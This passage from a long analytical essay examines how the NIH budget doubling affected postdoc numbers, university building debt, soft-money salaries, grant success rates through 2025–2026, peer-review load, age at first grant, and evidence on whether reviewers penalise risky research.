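The public may still have benefited from the extra postdocs through more research. In data on American universities from 2009 to 2022, Ginther and Rosenbloom found that one more postdoc per faculty member was associated with about 0.6 more publications per faculty member in biomedicine. Busier departments may both attract more postdocs and publish more, so this does not prove that postdocs raise output. If they do, they are paying for part of the research through lower lifetime earnings.

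Among applicants close to the cut-off for an NIH postdoctoral fellowship, winners later published more and received more NIH money than those who just missed. For doctoral students, Bourne proposes that whenever one on a research grant leaves, the NIH would move the money for that place into a training programme, so that it could set the number of students directly. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory already pays its students from fellowships and its own funds. They finish in 4.6 years on average, compared with six or seven nationally, but the school admits ten or fewer a year and can choose them carefully.

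### From surplus to shortage

The number of biomedical and health postdocs grew by about 30% after 2000, almost all of it before 2010. (Ginther and Rosenbloom also give a figure of 134% for that decade, which is probably an index value, meaning a rise of 34%.) Universities got better at counting their postdocs during these years, so the true growth may have been smaller.

After 2010 the number of postdocs stopped following NIH funding. It held steady while research grants lost value. From 2017 to 2022 the number of R01 grants rose by 31% and the number of biomedical PhDs by 7%, but the number of postdocs fell by 7%. Ginther and Rosenbloom found that an additional $1 million of federal research funding at a university was associated with about 0.8 more postdocs in chemistry, but found no clear effect in biomedicine.

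They suggest that biomedical graduates had learned that a postdoc helps only in academic careers, and that such careers were scarce. The pandemic and tighter immigration policy also reduced the supply of postdocs. By 2023 an NIH advisory group was worried about a shortage and recommended starting postdocs on $70,000 a year. The NIH raised its stipend for new postdoctoral fellows from $56,484 in 2023 to $62,652 in 2025.

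The surplus of postdocs eventually corrected itself because people stopped wanting the job, but this took more than a decade after the doubling ended. The trainee loop may still be intact. Between 2017 and 2022, the number of postdocs working on NIH grants fell by about 1,100, while the number of graduate students rose by 5,300.

### The building boom

New staff needed laboratories, and universities built them on an unprecedented scale. Between 2001 and 2006 they increased their research space in the biological, biomedical and health sciences by a third, according to Stephan. Some hoped to join the leading research universities, and others feared falling behind. Universities also gave new scientists money to set up their laboratories. In 2003 they typically offered a new assistant professor of biology about $400,000, and a senior recruit more than twice as much.

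Universities had to find the money for buildings themselves, because the federal government had provided little for them since 1970. Some had large gifts, such as the $50 million that David Koch gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology towards a cancer institute, and others issued bonds. Shortly after the boom ended, the Association for Psychological Science's *NIH in the Budget Doldrums* described how universities had borrowed in the belief that NIH budgets would keep rising.

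Universities expected to repay the bonds partly out of overhead, the money the NIH adds to a grant for the costs of running and housing research. A university can recover part of a building's cost this way over the building's lifetime, in proportion to the space used for federally funded research. If the scientists inside lose their grants, the university recovers less but still owes its lenders the same amount.

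In a 2003 survey by the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), medical schools were paying an average of $3.5 million a year on debt for buildings. Stephan gives $6.9 million for 2008, which is probably a forecast because her source, *Sustaining the Engine of U.S. Biomedical Discovery* by Heinig, Krakower and colleagues, was published in 2007. That paper describes medical centres facing shortfalls after scaling up during the doubling. The extra $3.4 million a year in debt payments is about the full annual value of nine average new R01 grants, and only a small part of a grant can go towards buildings.

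Medical schools kept planning new laboratories after the NIH budget stalled. *Med schools are building but the wells run dry* (*The Daily Pennsylvanian*, 2007) reported that 84 medical schools surveyed by the AAMC in 2006 planned to increase their research space by 26%. By then the NIH budget had been losing value for more than two years. Some of these projects were no doubt too far along to cancel, but that can hardly explain plans on this scale. Bourne (2013), in *The writing on the wall*, thinks each institution expected weaker competitors to fail and leave it their share of the money. Tilghman, by then president of Princeton, pointed out that not every medical centre could win more grants than the others.

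The overhead rules also favour buildings over people. Bourne concludes that under these rules universities would be "crazy not to invest scarce funds in buildings rather than people". Suppose the overhead rate is 50% and a professor earns $200,000. If a grant pays half the salary, the university receives $100,000 for the professor and can claim another $50,000 in overhead. If the university pays that half itself, it receives neither sum. But it can recover money it spends on a new laboratory through overhead.

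### Did they build too much?

In *Have Universities Overbuilt Biomedical Research Facilities?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015), Arvin, Bienenstock and Korn, senior academics at Stanford and Harvard, argued that there was no sign of general overbuilding. They compared universities' biomedical research space with their inflation-adjusted NIH funding. From 1987 to 1995, universities had just under 7,000 square feet per million dollars. The ratio fell to 4,300 in 2003 because funding had grown much faster than space. By 2011, eight years after the doubling, it had recovered only to 5,700, so universities were still short of laboratory space by the standard of the early 1990s.

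The three were defending overhead payments for buildings, which the biologist Bruce Alberts had proposed reconsidering. Their figures are still the best direct evidence on the question, and they weaken the claim that the doubling left universities as a whole with far more laboratory space than they could use. But this depends on the earlier ratio being about right, and universities may have had more space than they needed in 1990.

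A university could have enough scientists to fill a building and still be unable to pay for it. Space per dollar of funding rose after 2003 partly because inflation-adjusted funding fell, and universities needed that same funding to help repay the debt. Korn addressed both issues, as he also co-wrote the 2007 article on medical centres' shortfalls.

National averages can also hide individual schools in trouble, and Arvin and colleagues accept that some may have overbuilt. In *A recipe for mediocrity and disaster, in five axioms*, Bourne (2013) reports that many institutions struggled to fill new buildings with scientists who could reliably win grants. The leading universities kept their share of NIH money, so Stephan expected the losses to fall mainly on lower-ranked universities, which would have to divert money from other departments. The evidence fits a boom that the strongest universities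 could afford but that was risky for the rest.

### Salaries that depend on grants

Universities took a similar risk with people by hiring scientists on soft money, meaning salaries that depend on grants. As early as 1960, a panel of presidential advisers warned that professors whose posts depended on federal projects would become second-class citizens if the university took no responsibility for their pay. By 1968 almost half of medical school faculty received some of their salary from the federal government. More recently, Stephan writes, medical school scientists who don't treat patients have routinely raised close to 100% of their salaries from grants, even with tenure.

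The doubling made it easier for universities to add posts on these terms, and so did the surplus of trainees. Bourne points out that a university with many experienced applicants can insist that a new professor raise almost the whole salary from grants. A professor who lost a grant could therefore lose their income as well as their laboratory. Grants that cover salaries also have to be larger, and Stephan gives the growth of soft-money posts as one reason the average NIH grant grew so much after 1998.

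Bourne proposed that the NIH limit the share of a principal investigator's salary that grants could cover to 90%, then lower the limit by ten percentage points every five years until it reached 50%. Universities would have twenty years to find money for the other half, and would have reason to hire fewer people in the meantime.

Grants also cost universities money. In 2013 grants and contracts made up 26% of medical schools' revenue, second only to income from treating patients, according to the AAMC's *Academic Medicine Investment in Medical Research Technical Report*. But they did not cover the full cost of the research, so schools had to add their own funds. The AAMC's *Academic Medicine Investment in Medical Research* (2015) acknowledges that the survey behind the report, which 46 of 57 institutions answered, may not represent all medical schools. Across all fields, universities' own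 share of their research costs rose from 8% in 1963 to 20% in 2009. A school that expands its research therefore needs more money from patients, students or donors, even when its scientists keep winning grants.

This dependence persists. In February 2025 the NIH announced that it would cap overhead at 15% on all grants, which the AAMC said would have taken $6.5 billion from research. Universities can hire fewer people after such a cut, but they can't quickly dispose of buildings.

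### The NIH's own laboratories

The NIH's own laboratories are a useful comparison because their scientists do not compete for R01 grants and the agency does not rely on overhead to pay for its buildings. The agency employed more than 1,000 principal investigators and between 6,000 and 7,000 other researchers, most of whom had PhDs. The number of principal investigators still fell after the doubling. Freeman and Van Reenen report that one scientist at the agency's child health institute, which suffered especially badly, described the experience as "a completely new category of nightmare". Universities' borrowing and soft-money hiring cannot explain these losses. The most likely cause is that the budget stopped keeping up with costs, which would have forced some laboratories to shrink even if universities had expanded more cautiously.

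## Why did competition for grants get worse after the money doubled?

An applicant's chance of winning an NIH grant barely changed while the budget was doubling, then fell by about a third in the three years after growth stopped. By then the NIH was making fewer awards and scientists were submitting more applications than ever. The odds never recovered, even though by 2023 the budget had regained almost all of its 2003 purchasing power.

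### Steady odds, then a sharp fall

Freeman and Van Reenen tracked new R01 proposals, a category that leaves out requests to renew an existing grant:

| Year | Applications | Awards | Success rate | Success rate of first submissions | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 14,814 | 3,476 | 23.5% | 18.7% | $217,348 |
| 2003 | 18,738 | 4,526 | 24.2% | 17.0% | $345,426 |
| 2006 | 22,150 | 3,612 | 16.3% | 7.9% | $359,911 |
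| 2007 | 20,651 | 3,961 | 19.2% | 8.4% | $382,782 |

Between 1997 and 2003, awards grew by 30% and applications by 26%, so the success rate stayed at about 24%. Over the next three years, awards fell by 20% while applications rose by another 18%. If applications had stayed at their 2003 level, the success rate in 2006 would have dropped to 19.3% instead of 16.3%. In 2007 the NIH limited funding for existing projects to pay for more new ones, and the success rate rose slightly.

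Applicants' odds could have improved during the doubling if the average grant had grown less. The NIH spent about twice as much on new R01s in 2003 as in 1997, but the average award grew by 59%, while research costs rose by only about a fifth. If awards had just kept pace with costs, the same money would have paid for about 6,000 new R01s in 2003, enough to fund 32% of that year's applications and reach more laboratories.

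Scientists can revise and resubmit a proposal that fails the first time. Between 1997 and 2006, the success rate of first submissions fell from 18.7% to 7.9%, but about a third of revised proposals appear to have won funding in each of those years. In effect, the NIH rationed its money by making applicants wait. Freeman and Van Reenen estimate that the extra rounds delayed projects by perhaps a year.

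Their appendix covers all R01 applications, including renewals, back to 1980. It separates first-time applicants, who had never led a substantial NIH project, from those the NIH had funded before:

| | 1980 | 1993 | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-time: applications | 8,515 | 8,124 | 6,817 | 8,377 | 9,399 |
| First-time: awards | 1,903 | 1,269 | 1,545 | 1,720 | 1,384 |
| First-time: success rate | 22.3% | 15.6% | 22.7% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
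| Previously funded: applications | 7,404 | 13,465 | 13,666 | 16,325 | 19,822 |
| Previously funded: awards | 3,240 | 3,690 | 4,782 | 5,730 | 4,677 |
| Previously funded: success rate | 43.8% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |

(A summary table in the same paper gives first-time applicants a success rate of 21.3% in 1998, but that is the figure for 1997.)

Competition was nearly as fierce in 1993 as in 2006, but it eased before the doubling began. Between 1994 and 1998, applications fell by 12%, awards rose by 11%, and the overall success rate climbed from 25% to 31%. The doubling kept the overall rate at about 31% for five years, although the rate for first-time applicants fell slightly. The 2006 rates were still the lowest in the series for both groups.

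### How much of the squeeze came from the stop?

R01 applications stayed near 22,000 a year from 1999 to 2002 even as the budget grew, then jumped to 24,702 in 2003 and 27,654 in 2004. The length of grants may explain part of the delay. The NIH made about 780 more R01 awards in 1999 than in 1998, and if those grants lasted four years, their holders needed new money in 2003. Universities had also been hiring, and most first-time applicants are newly appointed assistant professors. The number of first-time applicants rose by 19% between 2002 and 2004.

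The surge itself probably created much of the demand for grants that arrived after 2003, so competition would have worsened somewhat even without the budget freeze. If the NIH had kept making 7,450 R01 awards a year, its total for 2003, the 29,221 applications it received in 2006 would have had a success rate of 25.5%. The actual rate fell from 30.2% to 20.7% between 2003 and 2006, so on this estimate about half the fall would have remained. That could be too high, because with more awards fewer scientists would have needed to reapply. It could also be too low, because new awards tend to drop when growth ends, even if the budget keeps up with inflation.

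The later recovery in funding also suggests that the freeze was only part of the problem. In 2023, with roughly the purchasing power of 2003, the NIH made 7,592 R01 and equivalent awards, almost the same number as in 2003, according to the NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026). But it received 35,072 applications, 42% more than in 2003, and the success rate was 21.6%. The comparison is approximate because the category now includes several newer types of grant.

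Berg found that since 1990 the NIH's success rate has tended to be lower when its budget was higher, with a correlation of −0.69. The two have drifted in opposite directions for much of that time, so the correlation doesn't mean that more money reduces applicants' odds. The success rate closely follows the inflation-adjusted budget per application, with a correlation of 0.89.

### Why a strong applicant writes a second proposal

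Freeman and Van Reenen offer a small model of how scientists respond to fewer awards. Each scientist wants one grant and can submit no proposals, one or two. Let p be the chance that a proposal wins, V the value of the grant to the scientist, and c the cost of writing a proposal. One proposal brings an average gain of pV − c, so it is worth applying if:

p > c/V

A second proposal makes a difference only if it wins and the other one loses, which happens with probability p(1 − p). It costs another c to write. The scientist therefore writes two if:

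(V/c) × p(1 − p) > 1

Suppose a grant is worth ten times what it takes to write a proposal. Scientists whose chance of winning with each proposal is below 0.10 don't apply, and those between 0.11 and 0.89 write two proposals. Those above 0.89 write only one, because a second would almost always be redundant.

Now suppose the NIH makes fewer awards, and a leading scientist's chance of winning a grant with one proposal drops from 0.92 to 0.80. At 0.92, a second proposal would have added an expected gain of 0.74c, less than the effort, c, of writing it. At 0.80 it adds 1.6c, so the scientist writes two. Together they give a 96% chance of at least one grant, up from 92% before the cut, but for twice the work. Other applicants must do worse, because there are fewer grants.

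When the NIH reduced its new awards in 2025, Joshua Jacobs, a biomedical engineer at Columbia University, did not know whether to close existing projects, write more applications or do both. In The Transmitter's *NIH awarded 37 percent fewer neuroscience-related grants in 2025*, he described a proposal with a score of 7 percent that he said would surely have won in previous years.

Larger grants have a similar effect in the model. If V/c rises from 10 to 16, about as much as the average R01 grew in cash terms between 1997 and 2003, scientists write two proposals when each has a chance of funding between 0.07 and 0.93, a wider range than before. A scientist whose chance is 0.92 would then write two even if awards weren't cut, and some weaker scientists would start applying.

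Competition also worsened at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of non-medical research at universities, after it decided to give larger grants so that scientists would spend less time writing proposals. Between 1997 and 2006 it raised its average award by 72% and the number of awards by only 13%. The number of proposals rose by 58%, and the success rate fell from 30% to 21%. Scientists submitted an average of 2.2 proposals before winning one award, up from 1.7. Easier electronic submission may have contributed to the increase in proposals. The NSF's budget had grown less than the NIH's, so competition can worsen considerably without a doubling.

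The model explains less well why total NIH applications rose after 2003. It predicts that fewer people will apply when awards become scarcer. Some strong scientists in the model start writing two proposals instead of one, but each weak scientist who gives up usually removes two applications. In the appendix data, most of the growth in R01 applications between 2003 and 2006 came from a 15% rise in the number of applicants. Applications per person rose by only 3%.

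Some of those extra applicants were probably the same people applying more often. A scientist who was rejected in 2004 and reapplied in 2005 counts as one applicant in each year, whereas the model has only one round. The average successful new R01 took 1.7 submissions in 2003 and 2.0 in 2006. But the pool of possible applicants is also fixed in the model, and universities had just spent five years enlarging it. Many of the new people depended on grants for their salaries, so they could not easily stop applying.

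### The load on peer review

The NIH received 3.3 applications for each R01 or equivalent award it made in 2003, 4.8 in 2006 and 7.7 in 2025. If a grant were worth ten times the effort of writing a proposal, a ratio used here only for illustration, applicants would have spent effort worth 33% of what the winners gained in 2003 and 77% in 2025. Writing a proposal can improve the research even if it isn't funded, but the total effort per award still rises in proportion to the number of applications per award. Each application also has to be reviewed, mostly by scientists who have applications of their own to write.

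The NIH has responded by reviewing applications less thoroughly. Its review panels normally discuss about half of the applications they receive, but under the NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), most now discuss 30% to 35%. Panels label the middle third "competitive but not discussed", and the agency can still fund those proposals. Applicants also get shorter summaries of their reviews. The NIH introduced these measures to clear a backlog after the government shutdown of autumn 2025, but extended them in September 2026 because of the number of applications. It had reviewed a record 33,640 for the May 2026 round of decisions and already had more than 35,000 for January 2027, with small-business applications still to come.

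One reviewer's account shows how this competition can weaken the link between merit and funding. In *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes*, the pseudonymous NIH-funded scientist DrugMonkey (2026) writes that the NIH used to fund nearly every proposal ranked in about the top 9%, but in 2025 that cutoff tightened to the top 4%. Many proposals that just missed the cutoff were rejected, while NIH staff picked others that appeared to have weaker scores. DrugMonkey no longer knows how to write a useful review, since any proposal in the top two-thirds might be funded. This is one person's view of a few review rounds, and the volume of applications isn't the only cause, because the NIH is also deliberately giving its staff more discretion.

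### The hypercompetition argument

Four senior biologists made the best-known case against this system in *Rescuing US biomedical research from its systemic flaws* (Alberts, Kirschner, Tilghman and Varmus, 2014). Shirley Tilghman had led the 1998 inquiry into the surplus of PhDs, and Harold Varmus's 1993 editorial had helped start the campaign for the doubling. The paper traces the problem to an assumption, dating from after the Second World War, that biomedical research would keep expanding. Universities built, hired and trained on that assumption. From about 1990, and more so after 2003, demand for grants grew much faster than the supply.

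Alberts and colleagues object to competition for the money and jobs that people need to do science at all, though they accept that competition over discoveries can be healthy. Writing applications leaves scientists less time for thinking and experiments. They rush papers into prestigious journals, cut corners and exaggerate their findings. Overworked scientists pass their manuscript reviews to students, and leading researchers are less willing to sit on grant panels. Talented trainees see all this and leave. Alberts and colleagues also argue that scarce money makes applicants and reviewers more cautious.

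There is solid evidence that competition had increased. New investigators were waiting four to five years after their first research post to win federal funding, up from one year in 1980. The evidence that this competition had damaged research is much weaker. The four base their concerns on "extensive observations and discussions", and they call recent reports of unrepeatable findings likely symptoms of the pressure. They do not compare fields or periods with more and less competition, so their experience, though considerable, cannot show how much harm competition did.

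They also overstated how bad the odds were, writing that the share of applications the NIH could fund had fallen from around 30% into the low teens. In Berg's figures, it was about 20% or slightly below throughout the decade after the doubling. Akst's *NIH Grants Funding Drops* reported a preliminary rate of 17.4%, which Francis Collins, then the NIH director, called a historic low. Some groups, such as first-time R01 applicants in 2006, did have success rates in the low teens, but the rate for the whole agency didn't fall that far until 2025.

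The number of postdocs stopped growing after 2010 and later fell, which also weakens the claim by Alberts and colleagues that biomedical science does not respond to ordinary market forces. They expected the supply of scientists to keep growing because foreign applicants still found American laboratories attractive and because the work is so appealing. Market forces did eventually reduce the number of people entering the field, but scientists who already had laboratories kept applying for grants in greater numbers.

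The argument is also a problem for anyone who wants to ease the competition with more money, including its proponents, who favour a larger NIH budget. They write that the system has no built-in regulator, so it rapidly absorbs every increase and then needs a bigger one. They would have Congress publish a five-year spending plan and update it annually. They would also reduce the number of PhD students and have laboratories replace some trainees with permanent staff scientists. If they are right about how the system absorbs money, those reforms would have to come first, or a new increase would end much as the doubling did.

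### Age at first grant

The average age at a first R01 was rising long before the doubling and reached 42.9 in 2005. Scientists aged 35 or under received 22% of R01s in 1980 and 3% in 2005. Freeman and Van Reenen attribute part of this decline to an ageing workforce, but even after adjusting for that, a young scientist's odds of holding an R01, relative to those of someone over 45, fell more than tenfold. They attribute most of the change to how laboratories work, with older scientists winning the grants and younger ones staying on as their postdocs.

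The doubling did little for newcomers. The NIH made 1,123 more R01 awards in 2003 than in 1998, and 948 of the additional awards went to scientists it had funded before. First-time applicants won 1,720 awards in 2003, fewer than in 1980.

The age then stopped rising. According to the NIH's *Age at First R01-Equivalent Award Remains Stable Since FY21* (2026), first-time winners in 2025 had a mean age of 43.1, almost the same as twenty years earlier, and a median of 42. The increase happened partly while success rates were good and stopped during a long period when they were poor, so longer training and later hiring seem to explain it better than success rates do. But the average leaves out people who gave up before winning a grant.

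The NIH has also spent years trying to help newcomers, which may have kept the age from rising further. Kwon's *Age-Related Bias in NIH Awards* describes a study that found that the number of grant holders under 46 fell between 1982 and 2014, but that the agency's more recent efforts were working. The NIH (2026) announced in October that it had given R01 or equivalent grants to a record 1,648 early-stage investigators that year, 25% above the ten-year average.

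### Success rates in 2025 and 2026

The latest fall in the odds came without a large cut in the budget. The NIH reports these figures for research project grants:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 51,883 | 55,418 | 62,592 |
| New and renewed awards | 11,052 | 10,265 | 8,161 |
| Success rate | 21.3% | 18.5% | 13.0% |
| Total spending on project grants ($ billion) | 25.4 | 25.7 | 26.5 |

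The Association of American Universities cites a higher success rate of 17% for 2025, from the advocacy group United for Medical Research. That rate may be based on people instead of applications, in which case someone who submits three proposals and wins one grant counts as a success.

Success rates fell about equally for new and established scientists. Among applicants within ten years of their degree, the share who won R01 funding fell from 26% to 19%, and among established investigators it fell from 27% to 20%, according to AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*, a summary by an association of nursing leaders. The squeeze after 2003 had also reduced both groups' chances by similar proportions, although established scientists' chances had been much better to begin with.

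The NIH attributes part of the drop in awards to paying more grants in full at the start. By Berg's figures, money that the agency committed beyond a grant's first year rose from 4.8% of its spending on outside research in 2024 to 7.75% in 2025, an increase of about $1 billion. At the average 2024 project grant of $620,265 a year, that would have paid for the first year of about 1,650 more grants. Awards fell by 2,104, so upfront payment could account for nearly four-fifths of the drop.

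This is a rough estimate, because Berg's totals include grants other than project grants, and definitions vary. He counts 743 R01s in 2025 that received more than a year's money at once, whereas the AAMC's *Multiyear Funding of NIH Research Grants* (2026) counts 367 that the NIH paid in full. The policy was also partly a response to delays and cancelled grants. According to the AAMC, these had left the NIH far behind in its spending by the summer of 2025, and it used upfront payments to commit the money before the year ended.

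Upfront payment explains less of the fall in the success rate than of the fall in awards. Even with 1,650 more awards, the success rate would have been 15.7%, well below the previous year's 18.5%. The remaining difference comes mostly from the 13% rise in applications.

The NIH published its 2025 rates in March 2026, so official figures for 2026 are probably some months away. Berg predicted that keeping upfront payment at its 2025 share would mean about 970 fewer new and renewed grants in 2026, roughly a tenth of the total. The AAMC found that competitive awards of all kinds had nearly returned to their 2024 number. But its *Tracking NIH Awards in FY 2026 (Oct. 1-June 30)* reports that at the end of June, R01 awards were still 18% behind the same point in 2024, and competitive project grants as a whole were 11% behind.

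If the number of project grants also finished the year 2% below its 2024 level, and applications stayed at their 2025 level, the success rate would be about 16%. But applications have probably risen. DrugMonkey expects a rate close to 2025's, partly because scientists have resubmitted well-scored proposals that weren't funded that year. A success rate between 13% and 16% seems likely.

The administration's 2027 budget request would have the NIH pay for every new and renewed project grant upfront. If all grants lasted four years and the agency switched at once, it could make only a quarter of the usual number of awards in the first year, half in the second and three-quarters in the third. The number would return to normal in the fourth year, after a total loss of one and a half years' worth of awards.

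## Did researchers turn to safer projects?

Since at least the 1980s, NIH reviewers seem to have penalised risky research both when money was plentiful and when it was scarce. There is some evidence that scarcity makes funding decisions more cautious, but little evidence that the surge did so directly.

Most of the complaints about caution come from scientists' own experience. Alberts and colleagues say low success rates lead young scientists to stay close to their postdoctoral work when they should be asking new questions, and older ones to stick to what has worked before. Sampat lists conservative peer review among the flaws that the doubling may have worsened, and he suspects this hurt innovative research.

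The economist Pierre Azoulay is one of the few people to have tested whether peer review discourages risky research. Azoulay (2023), in *Scientific risk-taking and grant funding*, observed that few ideas are as widely accepted as the claim that peer review punishes risk. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, noted how little evidence there was for that claim.

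### How scarce money could discourage risk

A panel that can fund three proposals in ten has room for one that might fail. If it can fund only one in ten, it can usually fill its list with proposals whose preliminary data show that the method works. Applicants learn to do some of the experiments before they apply and to leave out ideas that reviewers may doubt. In principle the NIH can take risks, because it funds thousands of projects and can expect some to succeed, but a scientist with one grant may lose their laboratory if the project fails.

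The NIH's scoring rules could add to this effect. Reviewers score each proposal from 1 (best) to 9, and the agency mostly funds proposals in order of their average score. Suppose it funds everything with an average of 3 or better. A proposal can then win even if half the panel gives it a 5, as long as the other half gives it a 1. If the cutoff tightens to 1.5, no more than one reviewer in eight can give it a 5. More generally, if the average score is m, the variance of the scores can be no larger than:

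(m − 1)(9 − m)

NIH reviewers score proposals from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The variance of their scores can be as high as 12 when the average is 3, but no higher than 3.75 when the average is 1.5. A tighter funding cutoff therefore requires reviewers to agree more closely, and unconventional proposals are the most likely to divide them.

The surge could also have favored safer projects because the NIH had to commit large budget increases within months, and established laboratories working on familiar topics may have been the easiest places to put the money.

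These explanations predict different timing. If scarcity was the cause, funded projects should have been safer in the early 1990s and after 2003, when success rates were low. If the surge was the cause, the shift to safer projects should have begun between 1998 and 2003. If peer review discourages risk at any budget, reviewers should have favored safe projects in every period.

### A penalty that predates the doubling

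*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) describes how Mario Capecchi, a scientist at the University of Utah, asked the NIH to fund three projects in 1980. Reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work. They thought the third, an attempt to target specific genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of success. The NIH funded the application but advised him to drop that project. He put nearly all his effort into it instead, and in 1984 the reviewers of his renewal wrote that they were glad he had ignored their advice. He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

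Scarce money can hardly explain the reviewers' caution, because scientists with earlier NIH funding had better odds of funding in 1980 than they did even during the doubling. But people remember this story because the risky project succeeded. Reviewers must have given the same advice about many projects that would have failed.

*Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021) uses a model to suggest that so many grant proposals are low-risk partly because grant reviewers have to judge a project before anyone has done it, whereas journal reviewers can judge the results. This would be true whatever the size of the budget.

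To test whether the NIH penalises risk, Azoulay and Greenblatt looked at which grants it renewed. Their data cover 103,164 funding periods of R01 and similar grants between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk in four ways, using the papers each grant produced. They then compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth, allowing for differences such as the scientist's age and record, the university's funding and the review panel. Overall, the NIH renewed 45% of grants.

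| Measure of risk | What counts as risky | Fall in renewal rate, safest to riskiest tenth | Same, also allowing for the grant's publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | A wide gap between the most and least cited papers | 9.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Disruption | Later papers cite the work but not its sources | 11.1 points | 4.6 points |
| Pivoting | Combinations of topics new to that scientist | 6.9 points | 9.2 points |
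| Standing out | Combinations of topics not found in similar grants | 4.0 points | 3.0 points |

The NIH renewed risky grants less often by all four measures of risk. Some of these grants may not have been renewed because the projects went badly, since the measures depend on published results and not on how risky a project looked beforehand. The number and quality of a grant's papers account for about half of the gap in renewal rates on two of the measures. The gap for pivoting is harder to explain this way, because it grows after adjusting for publications. It was also about as large for scientists who had announced a change of direction in their original proposals.

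The true penalty could be larger than these figures show, because they leave out applications the NIH never funded and ideas scientists never submitted. In a survey of scientists supported by Fast Grants, a rapid funding programme, 78% said they would change their research significantly if grant agencies' demands did not constrain them.

Some penalty for risk may be sensible, because many risky projects are bad. Azoulay and Greenblatt suspect that the penalty is excessive, partly because it was generally larger for new investigators, even though reviewers know least about what their work might achieve. Also, among the grants that the NIH renewed, companies' patents tended to cite papers from the riskier ones more often, which could mean that risky projects had to meet a higher standard. But the comparison uses averages, and a few very successful projects could raise the average for risky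 grants even if the NIH had held every project to the same standard.

Azoulay and Greenblatt also found that the penalty stayed relatively stable over the 35 years. Of the studies discussed here, theirs comes closest to comparing the years before, during and after the doubling. R01 success rates rose and fell considerably over the same period, so the penalty should have changed too if scarcity strongly affected reviewers.

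A stable penalty doesn't rule out a smaller effect. The study measures the penalty in percentage points, and the same number of points matters more when renewals are scarce. A ten-point gap is 22% of the average renewal rate of 45%, but 28% of the 2015 rate of 36%. Scientists may also have stopped proposing risky work as competition increased, which the data would not show. Azoulay and Greenblatt advise caution about the trend because NIH policies changed along with the level of competition.

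### The Howard Hughes comparison

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder, gives selected scientists long-term support and lets them change direction. It initially appoints most of them for five years, reviews them leniently the first time, and gives those it drops two more years of funding. An NIH R01 grant pays for a specified project, usually for three to five years, and a scientist with little to show by the end may not get it renewed.

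Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes. The prize winners worked in similar fields but relied mainly on grants from the NIH and other funders. The researchers gave more weight to prize winners whose records resembled those of the Howard Hughes scientists, and excluded people without a close enough match. Their preferred estimates compare how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

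By these estimates, appointment increased a scientist's total number of papers by 39% and the number among the most cited 1% by 97%. In a separate comparison, the Howard Hughes scientists also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least cited earlier work. Their topics after appointment overlapped less with their previous ones. The extra failures are important evidence that the institute did not simply pick better scientists, since that would be expected to produce more successes but not more failures.

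The study followed these scientists until 2006, so most of the period came before the squeeze on NIH grants. The prize winners worked through the most generous years in the NIH's history and still took fewer risks than the Howard Hughes scientists. This suggests that the terms of a grant affect risk-taking even when the NIH has plenty of money. The need to renew grants may be part of the reason. The two groups had similar results for about three years after the appointments and diverged only after four or five, by which time many R01 holders would have had to apply for renewal.

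But the comparison does not isolate the effect of those terms. Howard Hughes scientists also had generous research budgets, and they published no more papers per dollar than scientists funded by the NIH. The institute may also have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new. The blog Nintil calls the effect "huge, perhaps too good to be true" and questions whether a programme for a small elite could work on a larger scale. Azoulay and colleagues also say it is unclear how easily the programme could expand.

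### What scientists choose when the budget changes

*Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) reports two experiments that asked NIH-funded scientists to choose which projects should be funded. The scientists saw summaries of real projects with invented review-panel scores. The paper treats disagreement among reviewers as a sign that a project might be unconventional.

In the first experiment, 313 scientists ranked projects in groups of four. They cared most about the average score but slightly preferred projects that divided reviewers, which the NIH's formula does not reward. Raising the average score by one standard deviation made them 18 percentage points more likely to choose a project, while raising the variance by one standard deviation added 1.8 points. The preference for projects that divided reviewers was stronger when the project was close to the scientist's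 own field.

The second experiment tested the effect of money directly. Another 250 scientists each chose four projects out of ten. The researchers then told them that the budget had been cut and asked which project they would drop. They also asked which rejected project the scientists would add if they could fund five. The scientists tended to drop projects that had divided reviewers, but they did not add noticeably more of these projects when they could fund a fifth.

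If real funders behave the same way, scarcity makes them more cautious, and a later increase in funding does not automatically reverse that. However, the scientists had already passed over the six remaining projects, so they may already have chosen the most appealing divisive ones. Only 9% of the scientists invited completed either experiment, and their choices did not affect real grants. Reviewers can also disagree about a project for reasons largely unrelated to risk.

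Experiments on the reviewing stage have found more caution. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite work by Boudreau and colleagues, in which evaluators gave lower scores to more novel proposals. Lane and colleagues found that reviewers lowered their scores after seeing other reviewers' criticisms by more than they raised them after seeing praise. Carson and colleagues' participants may have been more adventurous because they saw finished scores and did not have to defend a judgment to a panel.

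### Novel research is not always risky

Packalen and Bhattacharya (2020), in *NIH funding and the pursuit of edge science*, found that papers building on newer ideas were more likely to have NIH funding than less novel papers. But papers that used the very newest ideas were less likely to have NIH funding than papers that used slightly older ones.

Jay Bhattacharya, whom President Trump later nominated to run the NIH, has also argued that the agency no longer funds cutting-edge science at the rate it once did. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, agrees and describes the grant process as slow, rigid and risk-averse. Such a decline would fit the claim that scarce funding leads to caution, but a change in the kinds of research the NIH funds could also cause it. According to *Encouraging Edge Science through NIH Funding Practices*, a policy brief from Stanford's SIEPR, the agency's preference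 for novelty would disappear if it funded basic and clinical research at the same rate. A shift towards clinical work could therefore make NIH-funded research look less novel even if reviewers had become no more cautious.

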